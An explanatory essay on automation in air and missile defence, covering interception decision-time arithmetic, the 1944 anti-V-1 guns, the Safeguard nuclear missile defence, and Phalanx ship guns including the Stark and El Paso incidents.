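# Autonomy in air and missile defence: short intercept times and the delegation of lethal decisions

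## How much time an interception leaves for a decision

Air and missile defence means finding aircraft, missiles, rockets and drones in flight and destroying them before they reach their targets. Armed forces mostly use guns and guided missiles for this, and sometimes electronic jamming. Defenders may have only seconds to act before an incoming missile arrives, whereas in many other kinds of fighting a soldier who is unsure of a target can wait and look again. Largely for this reason, armed forces let machines choose targets and open fire in air defence decades before diplomats began to debate autonomous weapons. According to *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), the technology dates from the Second World War and still works on the same principle, with a radar detecting and following the threat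 and a computer working out where to shoot.

How much of the decision to fire can be left to a person depends partly on the time available. The engagement timeline is the time from detecting a threat to the last moment at which the defenders can still intercept it. Tracking the threat takes up part of that time, as do the launch and flight of the interceptor (the missile, shell or other projectile that the defenders fire). The time left for deciding whether to fire is called the decision time.

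### The steps of an interception

A search radar detects an object by sending out radio pulses and picking up an echo. To track the object, the computer then joins successive echoes into a path with a speed and a heading, and often a second radar locks on to get a position precise enough for aiming.

Identification is harder. SIPRI found that most systems assess an incoming object by its speed and trajectory, including whether it is approaching and whether its present path leads into the defended area. This crude test works rather well for missiles, because no airliner flies just above the waves towards a ship at more than twice the speed of sound. It is much less reliable for aircraft, since a fighter and an airliner can fly at the same speed and height. Operators therefore load the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft into the system and mark out zones in which it is safe to fire.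 Many missile defence systems also carry identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio query to which a friendly aircraft sends a coded reply. A correct reply identifies a friend, but an aircraft that does not reply may be hostile, civilian, or friendly with broken equipment. IFF is uncommon on the short-range guns that form a ship's last line of defence.

If there are several threats, the computer ranks them by rules people set beforehand. A gun that protects one ship usually fires at the most imminent threat first. A system that covers a town can work out where each rocket will land and ignore those headed for empty areas.

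Then somebody must authorise the shot, or must have authorised it in advance. Engagement authority is the right to order or permit the shot under the rules in force. After launch, a guided missile still needs steering, either from the ground or by its own sensor, while a shell needs none and nobody can call it back. The last step is to assess whether the interceptor hit and whether there is time to fire another.

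*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of what operators of air defence systems actually control, places people at two points in this sequence. Operators help to judge whether a contact is a threat, and they initiate, approve or supervise the release of the weapon. The computer alone ranks the targets. Even a crew that authorises every shot therefore usually takes its targets in an order that the machine has chosen, and that order matters more as the number of targets grows.

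### Approval and veto

A person is in the loop if the system fires only when that person authorises the shot, and on the loop if the system fires by itself unless the person stops it. The veto window is the time available to stop it. These arrangements appear as settings on the crew's console. In semi-automatic mode, the system tracks targets and recommends shots, but a person must authorise each one. In automatic mode, it selects and engages targets that meet preset criteria, without authorisation for each one.

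Many systems have both settings, so they can't be classed simply as autonomous or not. The same launcher can need approval in the morning and run by itself in the afternoon. SIPRI assumed that short-range guns normally run with a person on the loop, and that crews of larger missile systems choose the mode according to the threat. It called this an assumption because it found little information about the rules that crews follow.

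Bode and Watts used a finer scale, adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey, with five levels of human control. At the first level, people deliberate about a specific target before they begin an attack. At the second they choose from a list of targets the program offers, at the third they approve a target the program has chosen, at the fourth they have a limited time to veto an attack, and at the fifth they have no part at all. SIPRI counts approval of a machine-chosen target as "in the loop", but Bode and Watts count it as "on the loop". They argue that at machine speed approval is in effect a veto, because the operator has time only to agree or object.

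That description fits a three-second decision reasonably well, but it fits a decision that can take a minute poorly. Even at three seconds, requiring the operator's approval differs from allowing a veto, because if the operator freezes, the weapon fires only under the veto arrangement.

### The arithmetic

Suppose that a radar first detects a threat at range R and that the threat flies straight at the defenders at speed v. They must hit it no closer than range r. The threat gets there after (R − r)/v seconds, which is the engagement timeline. An interceptor with average speed u takes r/u seconds to reach the same point, so it has to leave that much earlier. The system also needs d seconds to form a track, aim and get the interceptor off the launcher. Subtracting both from the timeline leaves the decision time T:

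T = (R − r)/v − r/u − d

If T is negative, the defenders cannot hit the threat at range r, however fast anybody agrees to the shot.

If a ship's radar is on a 20-metre mast and a sea-skimming missile flies 5 metres above the water, the curve of the earth hides the missile until it is about 27 km away. (The usual approximation for the radar horizon, in kilometres, is 4.1 times the sum of the square roots of the two heights in metres.) In this example, the interceptor averages 800 m/s and the system delay is 10 seconds. The inputs are illustrative and describe no particular ship or missile.

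| Speed of the missile | Decision time if the hit must come by 2 km | Decision time if the hit must come by 10 km |
|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s, just below the speed of sound | 71 s | 34 s |
| 850 m/s, about 2.5 times the speed of sound | 17 s | −2.5 s |

For the fast missile and the 2 km limit, the timeline is 29.4 seconds. The interceptor's flight takes 2.5 seconds and the system delay takes 10, which leaves about 17 seconds for a decision. The fast missile is less than three times as fast as the slow one but leaves less than a quarter of the decision time, because the system delay is the same for both.

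Defenders would insist on a hit by 10 km because interceptors can miss, and a miss at 2 km leaves no time for another shot. If the first attempt comes at 10 km, a missile at 850 m/s needs another 9.4 seconds to reach 2 km. A second interceptor needs 2.5 of those seconds to get there, so the defenders have about seven seconds to notice the miss and fire again, which is feasible only because they already have a track. But to intercept at 10 km, the first interceptor would have to launch before the system is ready to fire it. With these numbers, the ship can have time for a human decision against the fast missile only if it gives up the second shot, and strictly there is no time for the second shot even without a human decision.

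A faster interceptor would hardly help at short range, where its flight takes only 2.5 seconds. Detecting the missile further away helps more, since each extra kilometre adds 3.3 seconds against the slow missile and 1.2 seconds against the fast one. This is one reason navies want radars on aircraft. Attackers can shorten the defender's time by avoiding detection. General Sir Frederick Pile, who commanded Britain's anti-aircraft guns in the Second World War, described in The London Gazette (1947) how German raiders crossed the Channel below 100 feet and almost always escaped radar, which left no time to man the guns or get fighters off the ground.

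A shorter delay also helps. SIPRI gives six seconds from detection to launch for the British Rapier missile. Watts and Bode (2021), in *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue*, list six seconds for the French Crotale NG missile system and five to six for the Dutch Goalkeeper gun. These numbers come largely from trade and enthusiast websites, and Watts and Bode warn that many technical capabilities are not public, so they are best read as nominal. Cutting the delay from ten seconds to six would raise the lowest value in the table from −2.5 seconds to 1.5.

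Delays that short depend on automation. The Crotale's makers automated everything from detection to tracking to cut the reaction time. Automation takes over some of the crew's tasks, but it can also leave more time for a human decision. If a machine finds and tracks the target in two seconds and a crew would need twenty, whoever must authorise the shot gains eighteen seconds. The armed force can leave that time for the person to decide or use it to fire earlier, and the formula does not determine which.

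The times above assume one missile. If n missiles appear together and one person has to judge them in turn, each gets T/n. Four of the fast missiles leave about four seconds each, and eight of the slow ones about nine. These figures assume that the operator loses no time switching between targets, so the real times would be shorter. More operators help only if the work can be divided cleanly between them and each has the authority to act. In a saturation attack, where there are more simultaneous threats than the defenders can handle one by one, approving every shot becomes impractical well before the interceptors run out.

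T is an upper limit in other ways too. It is the time available if the radar detects the missile the moment it clears the horizon, which waves and jamming can prevent, and if the defenders wait until the last possible moment to fire. A system in automatic mode may fire as soon as it has a good track, which makes the veto window shorter than T. Warning from another ship or an aircraft gives the defenders more time. T also does not measure whether an operator can learn anything new in the time available. In 17 seconds an operator can check a speed and a heading on a screen, but probably cannot contact an unknown aircraft by radio and wait for an answer.

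### The guns against the V-1

The defence of England against the V-1 in 1944 is an early case of machines taking over most of an interception. The V-1 was a German flying bomb, a small pilotless jet aircraft that flew a set course towards London at around 380 miles an hour and a height of 2,000 to 3,000 feet. The first crossed the Channel on 13 June.

Anti-aircraft gunners struggled to hit the flying bombs, even though they had "targets that could not dodge" for the first time in the war, as Air Chief Marshal Sir Roderick Hill, who commanded Britain's air defences, wrote in The London Gazette (1948). The bombs flew too high and too fast for the light guns and too low for the heavy ones. They also crossed the sky too quickly for crews to work the radar and the aiming computer and then turn the guns by hand.

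In the formula, the problem was d. The American SCR-584 radar could begin automatic tracking when a target came within 18 miles, according to FortWiki's *SCR-584*, and a V-1 took nearly three minutes to cover that distance. Crews had enough time to decide that a flying bomb was worth shooting at, but they had no way to aim fast enough.

Three devices changed that. The SCR-584 radar, from the MIT Radiation Laboratory, kept its antenna on the target automatically once it had locked on. The M-9 gun director, an electrical computer from Bell Laboratories, used the radar's measurements to calculate where the bomb would be when a shell could reach it, and aimed the guns there. Its calculation relied on the target holding a constant height. Bomber crews soon learned to spoil it by manoeuvring, but a V-1 had nobody aboard to do so. The proximity fuse was a miniature radar in the shell that set off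 the charge when it detected the target close by. Older fuses had to be set for range before firing, but with the proximity fuse no person chose the moment of detonation or could correct it.

Alexander, a Royal Air Force officer, reports in the archival study *The Worsted Manufacturer, Roderick Hill and 'the most courageous decision'* that the guns destroyed about 10 per cent of the V-1s they engaged before mid-July. Over the following weeks the share rose to 17, 24, 27, 40, 55, 60 and finally 74 per cent. Duncan Sandys, the junior minister who chaired the committee on countermeasures, gave the same numbers in a press statement in September 1944, but sources differ on what they are percentages of. The *Otago Daily Times* (1944), which reported the statement in *Flying Bomb Attacks*, described the 17 and the 74 as shares of the bombs that entered the gun belt.

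Alexander's totals allow a stricter count, against every V-1 that the defences observed:

| | 12 June to 15 July | 15 July to 5 September |
|---|---|---|
| V-1s observed | 2,934 | 3,791 |
| Destroyed by guns | 261 (9%) | 1,198 (32%) |
| Destroyed by fighters | 924 (31%) | 847 (22%) |
| Reached London | 1,270 (43%) | 1,070 (28%) |

The guns did more than three times as well by this measure, and part of their gain was taken from the fighters, which now had less room to operate.

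The evidence doesn't clearly show how much of the improvement came from automation, because several things changed within a few weeks. In mid-July Hill and Pile moved the whole gun belt from the hills south of London to the coast, where the radars had a clearer view. Guns with electric drives replaced ones that crews had to turn by hand. The move also made it possible to use the proximity fuse on a large scale, since it was too dangerous to use over inhabited land. Alexander cites a wartime estimate that the fuse alone was seven times as lethal against V-1s as its predecessor, and puts the electrically driven guns' ammunition use at 100 to 150 rounds per kill, compared with 600 with the older fuses and radars. The move was complete by 19 July, but the success rate kept rising until September, which suggests that the arrival of new equipment and crews learning to use it also contributed.

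People still did much of the work. Footage catalogued by the Imperial War Museums includes a site commander giving the order to fire. A party of army officers and Bell engineers who toured the batteries that summer complained that the equipment demanded unreasonable concentration. Operators had to judge at any moment whether to trust the radar or the optical instruments, and they tracked by hand when ground echoes confused the radar or when two targets flew close together.

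The hardest human decision was whether firing would endanger friendly aircraft. During the first month fighters could follow a bomb into the gun belt, and gunners elsewhere had to make sure that no fighter was about before they opened fire. With fighters covering six miles a minute and excited crews watching the bomb, gunners repeatedly fired on their own side's pilots. Hill wrote of "a rising feeling of mutual distrust between pilots and gunners", and feared that the friction would soon limit the whole defence.

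On 10 July Hill decided to ban fighters from the gun belt from the 17th, and on 13 July he ordered the belt moved to the coast. The new belt reached 10,000 yards out to sea and 5,000 yards inland. Fighters crossing it had to stay above 5,000 feet, well over the height at which the bombs flew, and other aircraft had to stay above 10,000. Below those heights, gunners could fire freely. A V-1 flying straight across the belt took about 80 seconds, and the gunners did not have to spend any of that time checking whether it was a friendly fighter.

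Hill had settled in advance whose aircraft it was, with days to think and the advice of pilots, gunners and radar scientists, so that a gunner no longer had to decide in seconds. Operators of present-day systems do much the same when they program zones in which it is safe to fire. The method relies on the assumption that everything in the zone is what the planners expected, and it leaves the person at the gun poorly placed to notice an exception.

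The automation also failed sometimes, when shells with faulty proximity fuses shredded the tents of RAF Regiment troops who had camped on the coast in front of the heavy guns.

### Why air defence automated early

The case for automation has always rested on the limits of human judgement as well as the shortage of time. In April 1945 Ivan Getting, the Radiation Laboratory physicist behind a new naval gun-control system called the Mark 56, wrote to the US Navy's research coordinator that human operators guessed wrong, succumbed to "battle fever", were slower than a servo motor and could not use all the data efficiently. SIPRI counts the Mark 56 as the first automatic air defence system, but it reached the fleet after the war and never fired in combat, so it did not test whether a machine would judge better than a person under the stress of battle.

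Air defence also suited the machines of the time. Few harmless objects fly straight at a warship at the speed of a missile, and a computer can check speed and direction without anything like understanding. The defenders know which place they are protecting, so working out whether a missile will hit it is a geometry problem. The weapon also doesn't have to navigate. Bode and Watts point out that human drivers take many of these systems where they are needed, and the automation serves only to find and hit targets. A robot that had to search a town for enemy soldiers would need more abilities than a gun on a ship's deck.

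Holding fire against a real attack can also be deadly. A single V-1 killed 121 people in the Guards' Chapel in London on 18 June 1944, and in 1967 Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* with anti-ship missiles. Let p be the probability that a contact is hostile, L the loss if a hostile one gets through, and C the harm done by shooting down something harmless. If a shot always destroys its target, firing has the lower expected loss when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, or equivalently when p is greater than C/(C + L). By this rule, a commander who thinks a missed attack is ten times worse than a mistaken shot should fire at anything with more than a 9 per cent chance of being hostile.

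If a contact can only be a missile or a rocket, C is little more than the price of an interceptor and the risk from falling debris, so a low threshold is reasonable. If the contact might be an airliner, C is hundreds of lives and the threshold should rise steeply. But a crew that believes its ship is under attack will also set L at the lives of everyone on the ship. The argument for automatic fire against missiles is therefore much weaker against aircraft, where identification is also least reliable.

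By 2017, at least 89 states had automatic air defence systems, according to SIPRI, and 63 of them had more than one type. The United States had produced 11 different systems and Russia 8. Bode and Watts repeated the figure of 89 in 2021 and cited an estimate that more than 45 states have some 2,000 short-range ship guns and missile launchers between them. Their own catalogue covers a smaller sample of 28 systems, which at least 60 states have operated. They argue that long use of these systems has quietly lowered the standard of human control that states regard as acceptable.

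SIPRI's count of 89 is the number of states that own automatic or semi-automatic systems. The oldest model still in use, the Soviet S-75 Dvina missile, entered service in 1957. SIPRI could not establish how many of these states have ever let such a system fire without a person's approval, because armed forces publish so little about the rules their crews work under.

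## Safeguard and the computer-run defence against nuclear missiles

Safeguard, a US defence against nuclear missiles, is an exception to that secrecy because its designers wrote a long history of the project that is now public. The system was fully operational for only about four months, from October 1975 to February 1976. Its interceptors carried nuclear warheads, so only the President could authorise their use. After that, a computer chose the individual shots.

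Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, began studying defence against intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) for the Army in 1955, before any ICBM had flown. An ICBM's warhead travels through space, then falls towards its target at about 24,000 feet (7.3 km) per second. According to *Part I. History of ABM Development*, the first volume of the project history, the study team reported that December that reaction times would be too short for anything but automatic operation, with people keeping only a veto. The team thought that the 10 to 15 minutes of early warning could be handled more loosely.

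President Nixon announced Safeguard in March 1969. Its first task was to protect the silos of the Minuteman, the American land-based ICBM, against a Soviet attack, whereas an earlier plan, Sentinel, would have defended cities. Safeguard was planned to have up to twelve sites. The 1972 treaty with the Soviet Union on missile defences and a decision by Congress not to defend Washington left only one site, near Grand Forks in North Dakota, with a limit of 100 interceptors.

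### Spartan, Sprint and the time each had

The site had two radars, described in *Chapter 4. Safeguard System* of the same history. The Perimeter Acquisition Radar searched for warheads at long range. The Missile Site Radar had four faces covering the whole sky, tracked targets at up to several hundred nautical miles and guided the interceptors. Both radars steered their beams electronically, so they could switch between objects from one pulse to the next.

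Spartan, the long-range interceptor, was meant to destroy warheads in space with a large nuclear explosion. The 1966 plans gave it a top speed of 9,000 feet per second and a range of about 300 nautical miles (556 km). Even at top speed throughout, it would need some 200 seconds to fly that far, during which an incoming warhead would cover nearly 1,500 km. To use Spartan's full range, the computer therefore had to launch it while the warhead was still about 2,000 km away. That was well beyond the reach of the Missile Site Radar, so these launches depended on the long-range radar.

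Sprint was the last line of defence. It was a cone 27 feet long, and its designers expected it to accelerate at up to 100 times the force of gravity. *Chapter 9. Sprint Missile Subsystem* explains that Sprint had to be fast because it was to attack after the warhead had entered the atmosphere, where air drag slows decoys and debris more than it slows a warhead. Waiting made the warhead easier to pick out but used up most of the time available to intercept it. The *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles* gives a total flight time of no more than 15 seconds.

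The warhead's fall through the atmosphere takes only slightly longer. The times below assume that the warhead comes down at an angle of 23 degrees and keeps its full speed. A real warhead slows sharply near the end, which would add a few seconds.

| Height of the warhead | Time left before it reaches the ground |
|---|---|
| 100 km, roughly the edge of space | 35 s |
| 60 km | 21 s |
| 15 km | 5 s |

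Suppose that drag has separated the decoys from the warhead by the time they fall to an altitude of 60 km, and that Sprint must hit the warhead before it falls below 15 km. The defenders then have about 16 seconds. If Sprint needs ten seconds to reach the warhead, six remain to identify the warhead, choose an interceptor and prepare it for launch. If Sprint needs 15 seconds, less than one remains. These heights are illustrative, but changing them by a few kilometres would not give a person time to study the target and approve the shot.

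The attack would probably also involve many warheads. The 1955 team thought that a defence might have to engage up to 20 targets a minute. Adding operators would not have helped much, because they could not have divided the targets between them. Each nuclear explosion could destroy other interceptors nearby and block radar in part of the sky, so whoever chose one shot had to take account of all the others.

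### What people decided and what the computer decided

Before any interceptor could leave its silo, the President's authorisation had to go to the North American Air Defense Command at Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. The command then sent a coded release message to the missile site in North Dakota, where equipment decoded it and displayed it to the crew. A second coded message went to a switch in every launch cell. Until the switch received it, the computer's launch orders could not reach the missile.

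The officers at Cheyenne Mountain also received attack warnings and intelligence from outside Safeguard, and they had minutes to compare these with what Safeguard's radars showed.

Search and tracking ran day and night, with or without a release. Brown, Fabisch and Rifenberg, three of the system's engineers, describe the machinery in *SAFEGUARD Data-Processing System* (1975): up to ten processors worked in parallel, and the programs had to send the radars new commands every few milliseconds. The project history lets one follow a single object through the rest of the process:

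1. The computer joined the radar echoes into a track and predicted where the object would come down. It filtered out meteors and objects that would miss the continental United States.
2. It estimated what the attackers were aiming at and ranked the objects by their probability of being warheads. For objects already in the atmosphere, it used the rate at which they slowed.
3. It chose a meeting point and an interceptor. It avoided points where the explosion would blind the radar or damage other interceptors, and kept Spartan's explosions out of the corridors that departing Minuteman missiles would use.
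4. It ordered the missile to warm up, could run a quick test, and sent the launch order. If a last check failed, the launch equipment cancelled the shot.
5. It steered the interceptor by radio and sent the command to detonate. If a nuclear explosion cut the radio link to a Sprint, a timer on board set off the warhead at the planned moment.

After the release, none of these steps required human action. *Chapter 4* describes the human role as "a controller rather than an operator" and identifies the release as the only manual action the sequence depended on.

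The crew could intervene through a software hold on Spartan launches and a general order to hold fire. Bell Laboratories' *Part III. Management and Overall Approach* criticises the Army for insisting on three such controls (hold fire, force an intercept and destroy an interceptor in flight), which it describes as useful against aircraft but ineffective in missile defence. It does not explain why, but the timeline suggests that an officer with a veto over a Sprint would have had only a few seconds to decide whether an object was a warhead or a piece of fuel tank, with little to go on except the computer's own estimate. People had to authorise the release, but their supervision of each Sprint shot was nominal.

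### What the tests could not reach

Critics in the late 1960s argued that the software would be too complex to rely on. The real-time programs had 735,000 instructions, or nearly 2.5 million including the tools for building, testing and maintaining them. Bell Laboratories tested the software with real missiles at Meck Island in the Pacific and with simulated attacks at a purpose-built centre in Madison, New Jersey.

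The Meck tests went fairly well. *Chapter 5. Safeguard System Evaluation* counts 70 missions from 1970 onwards, of which 12 failed. Four failures came from the targets, three from Sprint, three from Spartan and one from computer hardware. The other was a target classification error involving a discarded rocket tank, and a second attempt at that mission succeeded.

The test conditions were easier than those of a war. The U.S. Army's *SMDC History* recounts that when a Spartan first intercepted an ICBM, in August 1970, the Pentagon acknowledged that the engineers knew the target was coming and that it carried no decoys. Another article in the Army's history series describes the first Sprint launch from Meck, that October. A false signal indicated that the missile had already left, the radar pointed its beams at the wrong place, and the missile was destroyed after 0.872 seconds. Range safety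 was partly automatic too, and no person could have reacted that fast.

At Madison, engineers divided the computer into two parts. One ran the battle software, while the other generated radar echoes of a simulated attack and fed them into the radar's receiving equipment. This "system exerciser" could simulate heavier traffic than anyone could afford to stage with real missiles. Bell Laboratories installed the same equipment in North Dakota so that the crew could practise and check the system regularly.

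Some of the most important functions were never tested under real conditions. Meck had six launch cells for its own interceptors and no long-range radar. Its tests involved no nuclear explosions, so its software left out the battle planning meant to work around them. The exerciser covered battle planning but relied on models for the nuclear effects. If the models were wrong about how long an explosion would blind the radar, the simulated tests would not have revealed it.

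In 1972 the engineers rewrote the rules for what Safeguard's computer should do when a saturation attack brought more objects than it could process. The schedule left no time to test the new rules fully, and they went into the software as "an untested capability". Under these rules the computer gave Sprint and its radar priority over Spartan, communications and the crew's displays. The crew could therefore have lost information when the attack was heaviest.

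Bell Laboratories had planned about a dozen basic tests of the complete system, followed by 25 harder ones to find its limits. In 1973, with only one site left to build, the test programme shrank to eight tests at ordinary levels of traffic.

When engineers repeated the same simulated attack, the overall result stayed about the same, but the sequence of detections and shots varied. Results that at first looked like faults usually proved, after analysis, to be normal responses to unlikely events. An officer watching a screen during a real attack would have had little chance of telling a malfunction from normal variation, since even the designers needed recorded data and time to do so.

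The project history presents the software's reliable running at Grand Forks, 24 hours a day, as a convincing answer to the critics. This record is good evidence against the fear that so large a program would keep crashing, but much weaker evidence that it would have performed well in an attack, since none ever came.

### Why it closed

Safeguard closed because it was too small to be worth keeping. The site had 30 Spartan and about 60 Sprint interceptors (Brookings, *Spartan and Sprint Antiballistic Missiles*). The Soviet Union had more than a thousand ICBMs, so it could have overwhelmed the site even if every interceptor had destroyed a warhead. The House Appropriations Committee voted to deactivate the base before it became fully operational, and it shut down on 10 February 1976. The Army kept only the long-range radar running, to give the air defence command information about attacks (U.S.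 Army Center of Military History, *Department of the Army Historical Summary, FY 1977*, 1979).

### Was near-autonomy reasonable?

John Hawley, a US Army engineering psychologist, has worked with air defence systems for more than 35 years. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) calls Safeguard "near-autonomous" and considers that reasonable for its mission, but not for the Patriot air defence system, whose designers adapted Safeguard's engagement logic. Safeguard was to fight the opening exchange of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where there was little to hit by mistake. People would also accept risks in a nuclear war that they would never accept otherwise.

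Hawley is largely right about identification, since nobody could mistake an airliner for a warhead falling from space. The computer's usual problem was telling warheads from decoys and debris, and a mistake during an attack would waste an interceptor or let a warhead through.

"The edge of space" describes Spartan better than Sprint. Sprint's warhead, of about one kiloton, would have exploded inside the atmosphere, fairly close to the launch site. Spartan's much larger warheads would have exploded far above the ground, but many of them over Canada, because Soviet warheads would have come over the Arctic. Large nuclear explosions in space can also damage satellites and electrical equipment over a wide area. There would have been few bystanders by the standards of a nuclear war, but too many to call the battlefield empty by peacetime standards.

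The risk was also tolerable only in a real war. After a mistaken release, the computer would still have fired only if it detected an object that looked like a warhead, such as falling space debris or a test missile off course. The United States would then have set off nuclear weapons over its own territory or its neighbour's. The explosions might have blinded its radars while its leaders were trying to find out whether an attack was under way, and Soviet commanders would have had to guess what the Americans were doing.

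In the expected-loss rule for firing, nuclear interceptors make C, the harm done by a mistaken shot, far larger than the price of a missile. L, the loss from holding fire, was only moderate, because Safeguard mainly defended missile silos and one missed warhead would probably have destroyed one silo among hundreds. Bell Laboratories observed that a wide range of reliability would have been acceptable for defending silos. With a high C and a moderate L, nobody should fire without being nearly certain of an attack. Once dozens of warheads are on their way, that certainty exists, and letting the computer choose the shots adds little risk. But the certainty has to come from the people who decide whether to release the interceptors, using evidence from more than one source.

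The government's Nuclear Weapons System Safety Committee required a new design for the launch-enable equipment after Bell Laboratories had sent it to be manufactured. The engineers resented the cost and delay, but the committee had good reason to insist, because the site regularly ran realistic simulated attacks through the same software that would launch the missiles.

Hawley's argument is weakest for another task Nixon gave Safeguard, stopping a missile launched by accident. The software had a separate operating mode for this. With no war under way, there would be no reason to accept a wartime level of risk. There might be only one object to judge, and an intercept by Spartan could leave minutes to judge it. A person could have made that decision, and the hold on Spartan launches would have been useful, though it was of little use in a mass attack.

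## Phalanx and the automatic guns that defend ships

Unlike Safeguard, automatic guns on warships have faced real missiles, and navies have investigated several of the guns' failures. Demand for these guns grew after 21 October 1967, when Egyptian missile boats at Port Said, each weighing less than 100 tons, fired Soviet-made Styx missiles at the *Eilat*, an Israeli destroyer patrolling about 25 km away. A Styx covers that distance in about 80 seconds. The *Eilat* was a British-built ship from the Second World War, and her guns did not stop the missiles. She sank, and 47 of her crew died.

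The US Navy's Phalanx is a gun that can search, aim and fire by itself. General Dynamics began designing it in 1969. In trials aboard the destroyer *Bigelow* in 1977, it exceeded its maintenance and reliability specifications, according to the US Department of Defense's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System*. The carrier *Coral Sea* became the first ship fully equipped with it in 1980.

### How the gun finds and hits a target

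Phalanx is a close-in weapon system, meant for use against missiles that have already got past a ship's longer-range defences. NavWeaps' *Description for Phalanx* explains that many similar weapons depend on separate systems for searching, tracking and firing, but Phalanx combines these in a single mounting. It needs little from the ship except electricity and cooling water, so it can keep working after damage elsewhere. It also makes little use of information from the rest of the ship.

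A search radar measures each object's range, bearing, speed, heading and height. The computer checks whether the object is coming closer, whether it could still turn and hit the ship, and whether its speed lies between a lower and an upper limit. It treats any object that passes these tests as a target. It does not check IFF, so a friendly jet flying towards the ship at a speed within those limits passes too.

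When the target is about 8 km away, a second, more precise radar takes over. It tracks the target and, once the gun fires, the outgoing rounds. The computer measures the gap between them and adjusts the aim to close it, a process that Defense Industry Daily's *Phalanx CIWS* calls closed-loop spotting. A gunner watching tracer does something similar by eye. The computer then assesses whether the target is destroyed and either stops or continues firing.

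Early versions of Phalanx fired 3,000 rounds a minute. Current ones fire 4,500, or 75 a second, and empty a full magazine in about 20 seconds. The rounds leave the gun at 1,100 m/s and can fly 5.5 km, but the effective range is only 1,486 metres. The table applies these figures to the two missile speeds used earlier. The assumptions are that the gun must destroy the missile at least 500 metres from the ship (an illustrative figure), that the rounds don't slow down, and that the computer can correct the aim only when rounds reach the missile.

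| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 850 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| From effective range to impact | 5.0 s | 1.7 s |
| From effective range to 500 m | 3.3 s | 1.2 s |
| Rounds that can meet the missile before 500 m | about 310 | about 150 |
| Corrections of aim that take effect before 500 m | 4 | 1 |

The gun can correct its aim only once against the fast missile, so its first aim has to be nearly right. A single gun can also fire at only one missile at a time. If a second slow missile follows less than about three seconds behind the first, it comes into range while the gun is still busy with the first, which leaves the gun less time to fire at it.

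A hit at such short range may not be enough to protect the ship. In February 1983 the frigate *Antrim* destroyed a target drone in an exercise, and the wreckage bounced off the sea into the ship, killing a civilian instructor. The Dutch Goalkeeper works much like Phalanx but fires heavier 30 mm rounds, which do more damage per hit. The US Navy also has SeaRAM, which uses sensors based on those of Phalanx but replaces the gun with short-range missiles that can hit targets further away.

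### What the crew sets in advance

In stand-by, Phalanx has power but does not engage anything. In manual mode (semi-automatic in the terms used here), its radar tracks targets and it is supposed to sound alarms, but it does not fire by itself, according to defence and industry sources in the Los Angeles Times' *Stark's Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning*. In automatic mode, it fires at anything that passes the tests. The crew chooses the mode and can adjust the speed limits within the range the system allows. Most of the human decision lies in these settings, because an officer who turns on automatic mode approves shots at objects nobody has seen yet.

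The length of the veto window depends on when the radar finds the target. The gun has to open fire when the slow missile is 1.9 km away, or the fast one 2.6 km away, for its first rounds to meet the missile at effective range. If tracking begins at 8 km, that leaves about 20 seconds to stop the shot against the slow missile and six against the fast one. If the radar finds the missile late, there may be almost no window. The Virginian-Pilot's *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter* (1996) reported that Phalanx can fire two seconds after detecting a target.

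An operator in manual mode has the same 20 or six seconds to approve a shot. That is enough time against a single slow missile, as long as someone is already at the console.

### The *Stark*: a gun in stand-by

On the evening of 17 May 1987, the American frigate *Stark* was patrolling the Persian Gulf, where Iran and Iraq were at war and attacking merchant ships. The United States was not a party to the war. An Iraqi Mirage fighter fired two Exocet missiles at the *Stark*, apparently by mistake. Both hit, and 37 sailors died.

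The Navy's formal investigation, which the US Navy (2018) has released with many passages blacked out, found that Phalanx was in stand-by throughout the attack. Its operator had gone to the toilet at about 20:50, some 19 minutes before the first missile hit. A senior technician had given him permission, but neither of the officers in charge knew, and nobody had taken his place. Neither the technician nor the tactical action officer, who was running the ship's operations room, switched the gun even to manual mode, and the *Stark* never fired a weapon.

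The Stark's captain, Glenn Brindel, said instead soon after the attack that Phalanx was in manual mode and that he could not switch it to automatic in time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Investigators Focusing on Stark's Failure to Detect Missile*. The investigators' finding deserves more weight because they took testimony from the people on watch, and Brindel was in his cabin when the missiles were launched.

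The ship's radar picked up the Mirage at 20:58, eleven minutes before the first hit, which gave the crew far more time than the gun needed. At 21:03 a radar operator asked to send the pilot a standard warning, and the tactical action officer told him to wait. The Mirage turned towards the ship at 21:05, and nobody in the operations room noticed. It fired its first missile at 21:07. A lookout saw a bright light on the horizon, which was first identified as a surface contact. The lookout later called out that a missile was inbound, but the warning reached only a sailor in the operations room and not the officer who could have acted on it.

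Brindel said in the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says* that he normally kept Phalanx in manual mode because in automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile. Iraqi aircraft flew over American warships every day, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*, and the commanders feared the political consequences of shooting one down.

That is a fair argument against leaving the gun in automatic for a whole patrol, but a poor one for leaving it in stand-by once a fighter has turned towards the ship. Phalanx fires only at objects within two or three kilometres. The Mirage was still about 10 nautical miles (18.5 km) away when the technician locked a radar onto it in the last minute, so the gun could have fired only at the missiles. In the expected-loss rule, C was close to zero for those few minutes, provided that no friendly aircraft was flying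 near the ship.

It is less certain that Phalanx would have hit the missiles. A badly connected wire had made it intermittently fail one of its operability tests. The crew had last fired it on 22 March, although the maintenance schedule required a monthly calibration firing. They wrongly believed they could do this only in approved gunnery areas. The missiles also came in about 30 degrees to the left of the bow, near the edge of the gun's firing arc, and the ship did not turn to give it a clear shot. Still, the Naval Institute's analysis found no evidence that the gun was out of action. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*, the Navy's investigators concluded that the combat system could have defended the ship if the crew had used it properly.

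### The *El Paso* and the *Jarrett*: firing at the wrong thing

On 13 October 1989 the cargo ship *El Paso* was practising with Phalanx off the American east coast. The gun hit a target drone and then fired again as the drone fell towards the sea, because the system still classed it as a threat. Some rounds hit the bridge of another American ship, the *Iwo Jima*, and killed an officer.

Both ships and the drone were where an exercise might put them, but the system checks only the target, not what lies behind it. This is an example of brittleness, the tendency of an automated system to fail in situations that its rules do not cover. A gunner might have recognised a falling wreck and stopped firing, although there would have been little time to do so.

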